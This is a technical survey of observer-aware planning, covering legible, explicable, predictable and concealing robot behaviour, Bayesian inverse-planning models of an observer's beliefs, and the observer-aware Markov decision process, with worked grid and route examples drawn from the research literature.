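# Observer-aware planning: choosing actions with another agent's interpretation in mind

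## What observer-aware planning is

Observer-aware planning is part of automated planning, the area of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing sequences of actions. An agent, such as a robot or a program, chooses its actions partly for what an observer will infer from them about the agent's goal, abilities or next actions. The observer may be a person or another program. Usually the aim is to make the agent easy to understand, as when a robot works beside people, but the same methods can also help an agent hide information from the observer.

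*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) introduces the subject with a driverless car and a pedestrian approaching the same crosswalk. A car that minimises travel time keeps its speed up and brakes late. It does stop, but until then the pedestrian has little sign that it will and may feel unsafe. Braking earlier makes the trip somewhat longer but gives the pedestrian early evidence that the car will stop.

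In their model of the scene, the car has a position from 0 to 30 and a speed from 0 to 4, and it can change its speed by up to two units at each step. The pedestrian moves one unit forward with probability 0.9 and otherwise stands still. The car loses 1 point per step at speed 2 or 3, 5 points per step at any other speed, and 1,000 points for a collision. The pedestrian does not know whether the car is aware of anyone crossing. An unaware car plans as if the collision penalty did not exist, so slowing to a crawl would only lose it more points. A pedestrian who assumes that the car acts sensibly on what it knows can therefore read early braking as a sign of awareness. The policy that conveys awareness best brakes at once and keeps braking until the car stops.

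In a variant of the scene, the pedestrian and the crosswalk are far enough apart that the car doesn't need to slow down, and the car has to convey this. Under the clearest policy, the car speeds up before the crosswalk, because a car that would soon have to stop would gain little by accelerating. What an action such as braking or accelerating conveys depends on the alternatives the observer has in mind.

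The simulated pedestrian keeps walking regardless of what the car does, so this observer is passive. Miura and Zilberstein concede that real people are not strictly passive, but argue that the assumption is reasonable for planning because the car has to adapt to the pedestrian, not the other way round. That seems fair for a first model, though a real pedestrian who feels reassured might well step out sooner.

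The car's planner works only with its assumption about what the pedestrian will conclude from the car's actions, which may differ from what the pedestrian actually concludes. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) likewise have the agent assume that the observer expects the agent to pursue some task. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, call this kind of belief about a belief a second-order theory of mind and write it as "R thinks that [O thinks that R's goal is G]", where R is the robot and O is the observer.

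The assumption can be wrong. If the pedestrian is looking at a phone, the car has given up time for nothing. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) describe a less obvious failure in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*. A robot has to darken a room, and it can close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs may take the least effort for a robot that has trouble moving around, but the people in the room may not know it has this trouble, so the plan would make no sense to them. A robot that modelled only the people's intentions would miss this. It needs to model how they see the robot itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that the robot can't observe the people's model of it, which can differ from the truth in any way.

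### The basic concepts on a small grid

A robot starts in the middle of the bottom row of a three-by-three grid. Goal A is the top left corner and goal B is the top right. The robot is heading for A and can step north, west or east, but never south.

Planners describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Its *state* is whatever matters for what happens next, here the cell the robot occupies, and its *actions* are the available steps. The *transition function* T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Every step succeeds on a dry floor, but on a slippery floor a step north might succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave the robot where it was. The *reward* R(s, a) is a number assigned to taking action a in state s, here −1 for every step until the robot arrives. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on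 the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the classic account of MDPs.

A *policy* π is a rule that names an action for every state, and its *value* is the total reward the agent can expect from following it. Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks them at each step, which comes to the same thing as a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the whole run ends. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands, averaged over the possibilities:

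V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′), summed over the next states s′.

With γ = 0.9 and a dry floor, a three-step route to A has a value of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. A robot that first goes east needs five steps, for a value of about −4.10. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state.

Three routes reach A in three steps: west-north-north, north-west-north and north-north-west. Each is worth −2.71, so all three are equally good in the MDP, but an observer gives the robot a reason to choose among them. Suppose someone watches every step without knowing whether the robot's goal is A or B. This hidden goal is the robot's *type*, written θ. The observer's *belief* b assigns a probability to each type, say 0.5 each at the start. After each step, the observer updates b by *Bayes' rule*, multiplying the old probability of each type by the probability that a robot of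 that type would have taken the step, then rescaling so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

To apply the rule, the observer needs some expectation of how robots behave. Let this one expect efficient steps but allow for lapses. Where two of the three possible steps are efficient, each gets probability 0.45 and the wasteful one 0.10. From the starting cell, west is efficient for A and wasteful for B, so after a step west the belief in A is

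0.45 × 0.5 / (0.45 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82.

A first step north is efficient for both goals and leaves the belief at 0.5. The route north-north-west keeps the observer uncertain of the goal until the last step.

The order of the steps also affects the observer's belief. Both north-west and west-north bring the robot to the middle cell of the left edge. After north-west, the belief in A is 0.82. After west-north, it is about 0.89, if the observer expects a robot in the bottom left corner to go north with probability 0.9 when it wants A and 0.5 when it wants B. The belief thus depends on the *history*, the sequence of states and actions so far, but an ordinary MDP reward does not. The central formal model of the field, the observer-aware Markov decision process (OAMDP), is an MDP whose reward may depend on the observer's belief.

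On this grid, the clearest route is as efficient as any other. More often, as at the crosswalk, a clearer plan is less efficient. Persiani and Hellström found that legible plans were generally less efficient across several standard planning problems, though the size of the loss depended on the problem.

An older model, the partially observable MDP (POMDP), also uses beliefs, and the two uses are easy to confuse. In a POMDP the belief is the agent's own estimate of the state of the world, whereas in observer-aware planning it is a belief about the agent that the agent ascribes to someone else. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the POMDP case with a corridor of four cells, the third of which is the goal. The other three look alike, and a move goes the wrong way one time in ten. An agent that starts in one of these three, without knowing which, assigns each a probability of one third. After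 it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities of cells one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

### Legible, explicable, predictable, concealed

Four terms for behaviour recur in this literature. Behaviour is *legible* when an observer can infer the agent's true goal from it early. It is *explicable* when it fits what the observer expects of an agent with a purpose. It is *predictable* when the observer can easily guess its next steps. *Concealment* is behaviour that hides the agent's goal or plan from the observer.

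Researchers did not always use the words this way. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) complained of overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings and proposed a taxonomy based on what the observer already knows. Explicability and predictability assume that the observer knows the goal. An explicable plan is among those the observer would expect for that goal, or close to them, while a predictable plan leaves few ways of finishing once it has begun. Legibility applies when the observer is unsure of the goal, and a legible plan has to narrow down the possible goals.

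A behaviour can therefore have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose the observer of the nine-cell grid knows that the robot wants A. All three shortest routes are then explicable. A first step west leaves only one shortest way to finish, but a first step north leaves two, so the routes that begin north are still unpredictable after that step. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the reverse case with a different grid, where a robot takes a roundabout path because its protruding arm might hit a wall. Once the robot is on that path, its remaining moves are easy to foresee, but an observer who has not thought about the arm finds the whole plan odd.

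Legibility is most useful while the agent is still acting, since the end state often reveals the goal. Explicability can change during a run, because a step that looks senseless may make sense two steps later, or the other way round.

In the taxonomy, hiding a goal is the inverse of legibility, because the agent keeps as many candidate goals plausible to the observer as it can, and hiding a plan is the inverse of predictability. Hiding one does not guarantee hiding the other. A stricter standard, security, requires the planner to produce the same observations whichever candidate goal is real, so that an adversary who reruns the planner learns nothing about which one it is.

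Deception may go further and plant a false belief. The distinction comes from *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017), which separates simulation, or "showing the false", from dissimulation, which hides the real goal. Chakraborti and colleagues use the two terms the other way round, while Miura and Zilberstein follow Masters and Sardina.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) later widened legibility, in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, from goals to any fact about the robot that the observer is unsure of. The 2018 survey also notes that the observers were passive in all the work it covered, and that nobody had yet looked closely at how expectations change over repeated encounters.

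### From robot arms to a general model

The field took shape in work on robot motion. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that the two properties are "fundamentally different and often contradictory", because legibility depends on inferring a robot's goal from its actions, while predictability depends on inferring its actions from a known goal. Roboticists had tended to assume that a robot that moves as people expect will also make its intentions clear.

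*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives a fuller treatment, using the example of a robot hand reaching for a green object with a red one nearby. Anyone who knew the target would expect the hand to go straight to it, but the first part of that movement fits the red object almost as well. A path that bends away from the red object makes the target clear early, but nobody would have predicted that path. Similarly, people make some effort to write clearly when someone else has to read the page, but fall back on habit in a diary.

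Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its intent clearer only up to a point. In the experiments in *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) restricted how far a movement could stray from the expected one. Legibility rose significantly with novice users within that limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and people became less sure what the robot intended.

A motion planner can reasonably guess that people expect short, direct paths, but it has no similar guess to rely on for tasks made up of separate actions, such as fetching, stacking or darkening a room. In a paper first circulated in 2015 and published at a robotics conference in 2017, Zhang and colleagues had people label the steps of a robot's plan with the subtask each seemed to serve, then trained a model on the labels to score new plans. According to Sreedharan and colleagues' notes on the literature, others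 extended legibility to task planning in 2018 and, in 2019, to observers who see only part of what the robot does.

By 2021 there were many methods, each with its own assumptions, and much of the planning work assumed that the effects of actions were certain. That year, Miura and Zilberstein introduced a common framework, the observer-aware Markov decision process (OAMDP), in which actions can have uncertain effects. The same model can produce legibility, explicability, deception or displays of ability when its reward is changed, though predictability fits less well. It assumes that the observer sees every state and action and that the hidden fact about the agent stays fixed. Lepers and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in 2025, which also gave predictability a more natural form.

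*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) deals with planning motion in front of several observers, each of whom sees only one region of the space and has a motive rated from −1 to 1. The planner looks for a single path that is legible to the observers with positive ratings and illegible to those with negative ones.

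## How the planner models the observer's inference

The nine-cell grid used made-up probabilities for what the observer expects, 0.45 for an efficient step and 0.10 for a wasteful one. A planner needs a rule that produces such numbers for any task, and the standard rule comes from psychology. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that people work out what others want by running a model of planning in reverse. The model describes how a planner chooses actions to reach a goal, and the observer uses it to find a goal that would make sense of the actions they see.

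The proposal assumes that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. Developmental psychologists had already found signs of this expectation in infants as young as six months. Observer-aware planning uses this account of human reasoning as the belief function B, the rule that turns a history of behaviour into the observer's belief.

### From action values to beliefs

The planner starts by solving a separate MDP for each type θ. If the types are goals, the MDPs differ in where the agent stops receiving negative rewards. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, the reward is −1 for a step to a neighbouring square, −√2 for a diagonal step and −1 for standing still, until the agent reaches its goal. If the types are levels of ability, the transition functions may differ as well. The solution gives a value Q(s, a | θ) for each action in each state, which is the total reward that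 an agent of type θ can expect if it takes action a now and acts well afterwards.

The planner then turns these values into choice probabilities. If the observer expected only the best action, a single lapse would be impossible under every type and Bayes' rule would break down. The model therefore makes worse actions less likely without ruling them out:

π̂(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a | θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′ | θ)), summed over the available actions a′.

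The hat on π marks this as the observer's expectation, which may differ from what the agent does. At β = 0 the observer considers every action equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. An action worth one point less than another is 2.7 times less likely at β = 1 and 20 times less likely at β = 3. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the units of reward. If a designer measures reward in minutes instead of seconds, β has to be 60 times larger to give the same probabilities.

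Finally, Bayes' rule updates the belief. If the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the new belief is

b′(θ) ∝ T(s, a, s′ | θ) · π̂(a | s, θ) · b(θ),

rescaled as on the grid. The transition probability T cancels out when it is the same for every type. It matters when the types are abilities, because a clumsy robot is more likely to drop what it picks up.

Miura and Zilberstein call this the BST update, after the three psychologists. In one of their mazes, with β = 1, a first step south has a probability of about 0.08 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. The step is unlikely under either goal, but it still raises the observer's belief in A from 0.5 to about 0.6, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters.

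Sometimes the observer sees where the agent ends up but not which action it tried. The observer then has to add up all the actions that could have led there:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · Σ T(s, a, s′ | θ) · π̂(a | s, θ), summed over the actions a.

Versions of the model differ in how they assume the agent will act after the current step. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) calculates Q for an agent that will still sometimes act suboptimally. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) calculates it for an agent that will act optimally from the next step on. In both versions, the observer assumes that the agent doesn't know it is being watched (the keyhole assumption). Modeling an observer who suspects that the agent is trying to influence them requires a different belief function.

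### A detour as evidence

Suppose a robot can take one of two routes, Direct or Detour, and the observer considers goals A and B equally likely. Direct has a value of −4 for both goals. Detour has a value of −5 for A and −6 for B.

With β = 1, the observer expects a robot heading for A to take Detour with probability

exp(−5) / (exp(−4) + exp(−5)) ≈ 0.27.

For a robot heading for B, the same calculation gives Detour a probability of 0.12. The observer's belief in A is therefore 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.12) ≈ 0.69 after Detour and 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.88) ≈ 0.45 after Direct.

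Direct is equally good for both goals, but it still counts against A because Detour is a smaller mistake for a robot heading for A than for one heading for B. Out of 100 robots heading for each goal, the observer expects 27 of the A robots and 12 of the B robots to take Detour. That leaves 73 and 88 on Direct, so a robot on Direct is slightly more likely to be heading for B. Whenever one action would raise the observer's belief in A, some other action must lower it, because the possible new beliefs, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each one is, must average out to the old one.

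With β = 3, the belief in A is about 0.95 after Detour and 0.49 after Direct. The observer now expects almost every robot to go Direct, so seeing Direct barely changes its belief. Detour is unlikely for either goal, but about 19 times as likely for A as for B. With β = 0, the observer expects both routes equally often for either goal, so the belief stays at 0.5.

A robot that wants A gives up one point by taking Detour instead of Direct, but the observer's belief that it wants A ends up 0.24 higher if β is 1 and 0.46 higher if β is 3. Whether the detour is worth taking can therefore depend on β, which describes the observer.

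The evidence is weaker when the observer cannot see the robot's actions. Suppose the observer sees only which path the robot ends up on, and one time in ten the robot slips onto the path it did not choose. If the values stay the same, an A robot ends up on the detour path with probability 0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.1 ≈ 0.32, and a B robot with probability 0.20. Seeing the robot there raises the observer's belief in A to only 0.62.

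### How closely the model matched people

Baker and colleagues tested several versions of the model in three experiments. Participants watched animations of small circles moving through simple mazes and were told that the circles were intelligent aliens.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 clips of an alien moving through a scene with three marked goals and a wall, which sometimes had a gap. Each clip paused before the alien reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien travel to a single visible goal from different starting points, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

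The researchers compared four assumptions an observer might make about the alien: that it has one fixed goal, that its goal can change on the way, that it may have a stop to make first, or that it wants whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlation between the predictions from each assumption and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Observer's assumption | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
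|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

People took into account the routes the alien had passed up. When the wall had a gap and the alien went around the wall anyway, they rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap. Under the last-move rule, the two goals were about equally likely at that point.

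The results support observer-aware planning less than the best figures suggest, because the standard OAMDP treats the agent's type as fixed. Its update therefore corresponds to the fixed-goal version, which had the lowest correlation in every experiment, though in the second it practically tied with the version that allows a stop. The fixed-goal version did badly when the alien changed course. If an alien went round the wall and then turned towards B, people quickly switched their guess to B, while the fixed-goal version still rated A as more likely. All four versions made similar predictions for most of the clips in the first experiment, so the fixed-goal version may be good enough for ordinary behaviour, but agents that plan for an observer are more likely than others to take unusual paths.

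If an observer thinks that goals can change, the robot's earlier actions count for less as time passes. In the 2007 version of this model, some of each goal's probability passes to the other goals before every new step. With a 0.25 chance of a change, a belief of 0.69 in A after Detour would drop to 0.60 before the robot did anything else. The robot would therefore have to keep showing its goal, even if it had made it clear early on.

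A high correlation shows that people's average ratings rose and fell with the model's probabilities, but the probabilities could still be too extreme or too cautious. A high correlation may not help a designer choose β either. In the 2007 paper, which reports a nearly identical first experiment, Baker and colleagues tried values of β from 0.25 to 4, and the correlation for the fixed-goal version only ranged from 0.78 to 0.83. Participants also had an easier task than a pedestrian at a crosswalk, since in the first two experiments they could see all the candidate goals on the screen, and in all three they knew they were watching an intelligent being.

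### Other belief functions

Solving a whole MDP for each type can take too long when a task has a great many states. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, need only two runs of an ordinary planner for each goal. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, and the other finds the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the probability of the observations given goal G is

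P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ)).

For Detour, Δ is 1 if the goal is A and 2 if it is B. With β = 1, the likelihoods of Detour are 0.27 and 0.12, as before. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the goal.

The two methods agree here because there are only two routes. With more routes they can differ, because Ramírez and Geffner's formula uses only the best plan of each kind. In their example, only one of four equally good plans contains the observed actions. Counting all four would give those actions a probability of 1/4, but the formula gives 1/2. The method also assumes that the effects of actions are certain and that the agent and the observer both know the starting situation.

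Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of planning problem, using part of a hidden plan as evidence. Given half of the plan's actions, and with an optimal planner calculating the costs, the method always ranked the true goal among the most likely. But on a block-stacking task with 20 candidate words to spell, this took about 24 minutes per problem on average on the computers of the time. A greedy planner took 53 seconds but ranked the true goal among the most likely only 54% of the time. Speed matters for observer-aware planning because the planner may have to repeat the inference for many possible courses of action. Computers generated all the plans in these tests, so the results do not show whether people make the same inferences.

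A robot arm can follow infinitely many paths, so Dragan and Srinivasa work with the extra cost of a path instead. They take the cost of the motion so far, add the cheapest way to finish and subtract the cost of the best path from the start. Each goal's probability is then proportional to its prior multiplied by exp(−extra cost). Detour costs 1 extra for A and 2 extra for B, which gives a belief in A of 0.73. Direct costs nothing extra for either goal and leaves the belief at exactly 0.5. The small effect against A disappears because the formula compares each path only with the best one and ignores the lapses that the robot could have made but didn't. (Dragan and Srinivasa use the letter β for something else, the limit on how far a motion may stray from the expected one.)

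Persiani and Hellström divide the lowest cost of any plan by the lowest cost of any plan that includes the observed actions, so a wasted step counts for less on a long trip than on a short one. For Detour, this ratio is 4/5 for A and 4/6 for B. With a temperature of 1, the belief in A rises only to 0.53, compared with 0.69 under the standard model with β = 1. A designer therefore can't reuse a setting from one formula in another.

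Strouse and colleagues (2018) used a method with no explicit belief. As Miura and Zilberstein describe it, the agent learns by trial and error to raise the *mutual information* between its actions and its goals, or to lower it to hide its goals. Mutual information measures how much an action reveals about the goal on average. It is only about 0.03 bits for the choice between Direct and Detour at β = 1. If A robots always took Detour and B robots always took Direct, it would be 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely goals.

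The mutual information would also be 1 bit if the robots did the opposite, with A robots on Direct and B robots on Detour. An observer who had learned this habit would understand them perfectly, but a newcomer who expected efficient robots would guess wrong. Mutual information on its own therefore suits an observer who already knows how the agent behaves.

### When the assumed observer is wrong

All these methods depend on guesses about the observer. If a planner uses β = 3 for an observer who is better described by β = 1, it predicts that Detour will raise the belief in A to 0.95, when the belief actually rises only to 0.69. The robot may then stop signalling too early. If the planner's β is too low, the robot may waste effort on signals that the observer no longer needs.

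β has no standard value. Across three experiments by Baker and colleagues, the best-fitting model used a β of 2 for current goals, 0.5 for earlier goals and 5 for future routes. Baker and colleagues suggest that the low value of 0.5 may partly reflect the instructions, which mentioned that scientists were not sure how the aliens, the agents in the experiment, decided where to go. What people hear about an agent beforehand may therefore change how much they infer from its actions.

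A wrong prior has a less lasting effect. Suppose the robot usually goes to B, so the observer initially gives A a probability of only 0.2. With β = 1, Detour raises this to 0.36, but the observer still thinks B is more likely. A second, equally strong piece of evidence would raise the probability of A to 0.56.

More evidence cannot fix an incomplete list of types, because Bayes' rule assigns probability only to explanations on the list. Suppose the observer gives a prior probability of 0.1 to a broken robot that picks its route at random, and splits the rest equally between A and B. With β = 3, after Detour the observer assigns probability 0.69 to the robot being broken and 0.29 to it wanting A. A planner that modeled only A and B would have expected 0.95 for A.

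An incomplete list of goals may also explain why extreme exaggeration confused people in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments. In a scene with two goals, their planner could always raise its legibility score by bending the path further away from the wrong goal. On the more extreme paths, however, people's belief that the robot was heading for neither goal rose significantly. Limiting the exaggeration keeps the robot to motions for which the two listed goals still reasonably describe what people are considering.

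The observer may also misunderstand the task. Suppose something blocks the direct route and only the robot knows. A robot heading for B must then take Detour, and an observer with β = 1 wrongly raises its belief that the robot is heading for A to 0.69.

Persiani and Hellström give the planner two versions of the task. In their example, a scout robot searches a dangerous building while a commander follows its position on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot uses the commander's map to work out how clearly each route would reveal its destination, and its own map to calculate the route's cost. The route it chooses crosses some obstacles, so it costs more than the shortest one, but it stays away from other rooms that the commander might think the robot is heading for. This works only if the robot has a good idea of what is on the commander's map. If the two maps differ too much, the robot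 may have to explain itself instead.

### Learned observers

A planner could also learn from data how people interpret behaviour. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained observer models to predict which goal people would infer. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) cites one such model, SLOT-V (2022), which was designed for planning robot arm motions. A learned model could in principle capture reactions that a formula misses, such as deciding that the robot wants neither object, but only if the training data included those reactions.

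*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a shift from hand-designed cost functions to methods that learn the features of legible motion from data. This saves manual tuning, but a robot can learn what legible motion looks like without learning how an observer's belief changes from step to step.

A language model can replace the solved MDPs. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together, and the robot has to work out which target the person has in mind. For each possible target, a language model generates plausible actions for the person and compares them with what the person has done. The robot's planner uses the resulting belief over targets to choose its next action. This avoids computing an optimal policy for every target. Here, however, the robot is observing the person. An observer-aware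 planner would need the language model to predict what the person infers from the robot's actions.

Some recent planners still use a hand-built model of the observer. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, the modelled observer favours whichever goal the robot's path reaches most efficiently. The planner also scores legibility with a fixed cost function instead of a learned reward, because this gives designers more control over what the path should achieve.

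## The observer-aware Markov decision process

An agent that can predict what an observer will conclude still has to decide which conclusions are worth causing, and how much time or effort to spend on them. The OAMDP turns this into a single planning problem. Miura and Zilberstein define it by eight parts:

⟨S, A, T, γ, s₀, Θ, B, R⟩.

The states S, actions A, transition function T, discount factor γ and starting state s₀ are the same as in an ordinary MDP. Θ is a finite set of types, such as possible goals, intentions or abilities. Miura and Zilberstein compare these types to the types in Bayesian games, where each player has private information that the others can only guess.

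B is the belief function, which turns a history into the observer's belief. It includes the observer's prior, rationality parameter β and model of the task. R is the reward, which depends on the state, the action and the observer's belief.

The agent's true type, θ*, is not on the list. It matters mainly for deciding which beliefs are desirable, so the designer writes it into R. To make a robot show that it is heading for A, the designer might have R penalise the probability that the observer assigns to B. If R rewards that probability instead, the same model describes a robot that pretends to be heading for B.

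In their 2024 version, Miura and Zilberstein split the reward into a task part and a belief part:

R(s, a, b) = λ · R_task(s, a) + (1 − λ) · R_belief(b), with λ between 0 and 1.

At λ = 1 the agent ignores the observer, and at λ = 0 it cares only about what the observer thinks. The agent looks for a policy π with the highest value,

V = E[ Σ γᵗ · R(Sₜ, Aₜ, B(Hₜ)) ], summed over the time steps t = 0, 1, …, K.

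Here Hₜ is the history up to time t, K is the planning horizon, and E is the expectation over runs under π. The belief B(Hₜ) reflects only what happened before action Aₜ. What the observer learns from an action therefore affects the reward only from the next step onward, and what it learns from the final action has no effect.

R is separate from the rewards that the observer attributes to the agent, so, as Lepers and colleagues point out, the agent's behaviour will rarely match any of the types exactly. The observer is comparing a robot whose only goal is to reach A with one whose only goal is to reach B, while the real robot also has the goal of being understood.

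### One cell, two rewards

Suppose a robot in the same nine-cell grid is heading for A on a dry floor, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. Each step subtracts 1 point from the task part, and the belief part is minus the probability that the observer assigns to B. The three shortest routes, which were equally good in the MDP, now have different values.

| Route | Belief in A before each step | Value |
|---|---|---|
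| West, north, north | 0.50, 0.82, 0.89 | −1.73 |
| North, west, north | 0.50, 0.50, 0.82 | −1.90 |
| North, north, west | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | −2.03 |

Two routes pass through the middle cell of the left edge, and both end with a step north from it. That step earns −0.55 if the robot reached the cell by moving west then north, and −0.59 if it moved north then west. A reward that depends only on the state and the action cannot give both values.

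The best action can also depend on the history, so a policy that assigns one action to each state can be suboptimal. Suppose a robot whose goal is A must choose between Direct and Detour. Detour scores one point less, and the designer adds a reward of 10 points times the observer's belief in A after the choice. With β = 1 and a belief of 0.5, Detour leaves the belief 0.24 higher than Direct would. This adds 2.4 points, so the robot should take Detour. If earlier steps have already raised the belief to 0.9, Detour raises it to 0.95 and Direct lowers it to 0.88. The difference now adds only 0.7 points, so the robot should take Direct.

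Treating the whole history as the state would solve the problem, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three actions available at every step, there are about 3.5 billion possible histories after 20 steps, even if every action has a deterministic effect.

A Bayesian observer makes a much shorter summary possible. Bayes' rule calculates the new belief b′ from the old belief b, the state s, the action a and the next state s′. It doesn't matter how the observer arrived at b. The pair (s, b) therefore contains everything the agent needs:

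P(s′, b′ | s, b, a) = T(s, a, s′) if b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives, and 0 otherwise.

The reward also depends only on the pair and the action. The problem is therefore an ordinary MDP whose states are these pairs, and an optimal policy can assign one action to each pair.

The new MDP can have infinitely many states, though. If the robot on the grid steps west from its starting cell and then back east, the observer's odds of A against B fall by a tenth, and its belief in A drops from 0.50 to 0.47. A second trip lowers that belief to 0.45, and every further trip ends in the same cell with a new belief.

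Other belief functions need more or less memory than this. In Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, if each step costs the same whatever the goal, the cost of the path so far is the same for every goal and cancels out. The belief then depends only on where the robot is. On the grid, moving north then west would leave the belief at 0.88, as would moving west then north, so the planner would need only the robot's cell. Ramírez and Geffner's formula needs more than the pair because it compares plans that contain all the observed actions with plans that don't. The planner therefore has to remember those actions.

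### How it differs from a POMDP

An OAMDP with a Bayesian observer resembles a POMDP, which planners also solve by treating beliefs as part of the state. But Miura and Zilberstein found that neither model is a special case of the other.

| | POMDP | OAMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Whose belief | The agent's own | The observer's, as the agent models it |
| What it is about | The state of the world | The agent's type |
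| What changes it | The agent's actions and what it then observes | The agent's actions and the states they lead to |
| What the reward depends on | State and action | State, action and belief |

In a POMDP, the belief also determines how likely each next observation is. In Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor, an agent that gives each of the three look-alike cells a probability of one third estimates a 0.33 chance of seeing the goal after moving east. If it doesn't see the goal, its belief changes, and its estimate for a second move east is 0.45. In an OAMDP, the next state depends only on the actual state and the action. On a slippery grid, a step north succeeds with probability 0.9 whatever the observer believes.

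Miura and Zilberstein show that an OAMDP can't be written as a POMDP in which the hidden state is the pair of physical state and type, and the observation is the agent's action together with the state it led to. A POMDP's observation probabilities apply after the agent has acted. Once a robot has taken Detour, an onlooker who can see it will see Detour with probability 1, whether the robot wants A or B, so the observation carries no information about the goal. In an OAMDP, the onlooker infers the goal from how likely each type was to choose Detour, 0.27 for A and 0.12 for B. These numbers can't serve as observation probabilities, because they don't add up to 1 over the observations that are possible after Detour.

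### The shape of the value function

Many POMDP algorithms rely on value functions that are *piecewise linear and convex*. Suppose an agent must open one of two doors and believes with probability b that a prize of 10 is behind the left one and otherwise behind the right. Opening the left door has an expected value of 10b, and opening the right door 10(1 − b). Plotted against b, these are two straight lines, and the value of the better choice is their upper edge, a V with its lowest point at b = 0.5. Longer plans add more lines, but over any finite horizon the upper edge still consists of straight pieces and never bulges upwards. An algorithm can therefore store the lines, known as α-vectors, instead of a value for every belief.

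This works because the expected reward in a POMDP is an average of the rewards in each state, weighted by the belief. An OAMDP's reward can depend on the belief in any way. For example, Miura and Zilberstein's 2021 experiments used minus the Euclidean distance between the belief and certainty in the true type. If there are three types and the first is the true one, the beliefs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give a reward of −0.71, while the belief halfway between them, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), gives −0.61. This reward isn't convex, because a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than the average of the two ends.

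Even a reward that is linear in the observer's belief can produce a nonlinear value function, because Bayes' rule is nonlinear. With β = 1, seeing Detour raises the observer's belief in A from 0.5 to 0.69 but leaves beliefs of 0 and 1 unchanged. Belief updates in a POMDP are also nonlinear, but there the planner multiplies the value of each new belief by the probability of the observation that leads to it. This cancels the division by the same probability in Bayes' rule, so linear functions of the belief stay linear. A robot that has chosen Detour takes it with probability 1, however unlikely the observer thought it was, so the division in Bayes' rule is not cancelled.

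Lepers and colleagues note that optimal values may also have local discontinuities. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) had already described this property for OAMDPs.

Impossible events can create a jump. Suppose the observer wonders whether a robot can lift a heavy block and assumes that an unable robot never succeeds. If the observer gives "able" any positive probability, even 0.001, one successful lift raises it to 1. If the probability is exactly 0, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero, so the updated belief is undefined. If the designer leaves the belief at 0 in that case, the updated belief jumps from 0 to 1 when the initial probability rises above 0.

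The standard rule with a finite β gives every action some probability under every type. If the types also share one transition function and the reward has no jumps, the values have no jumps either, at least over a finite horizon, though they can still change steeply.

Where the value jumps, the value at one belief may be a poor estimate of the value at a belief right next to it. The algorithm by Lepers and colleagues therefore stores bounds for individual beliefs and does not extend them to neighbouring ones.

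### Rewards for knowing and rewards for a history

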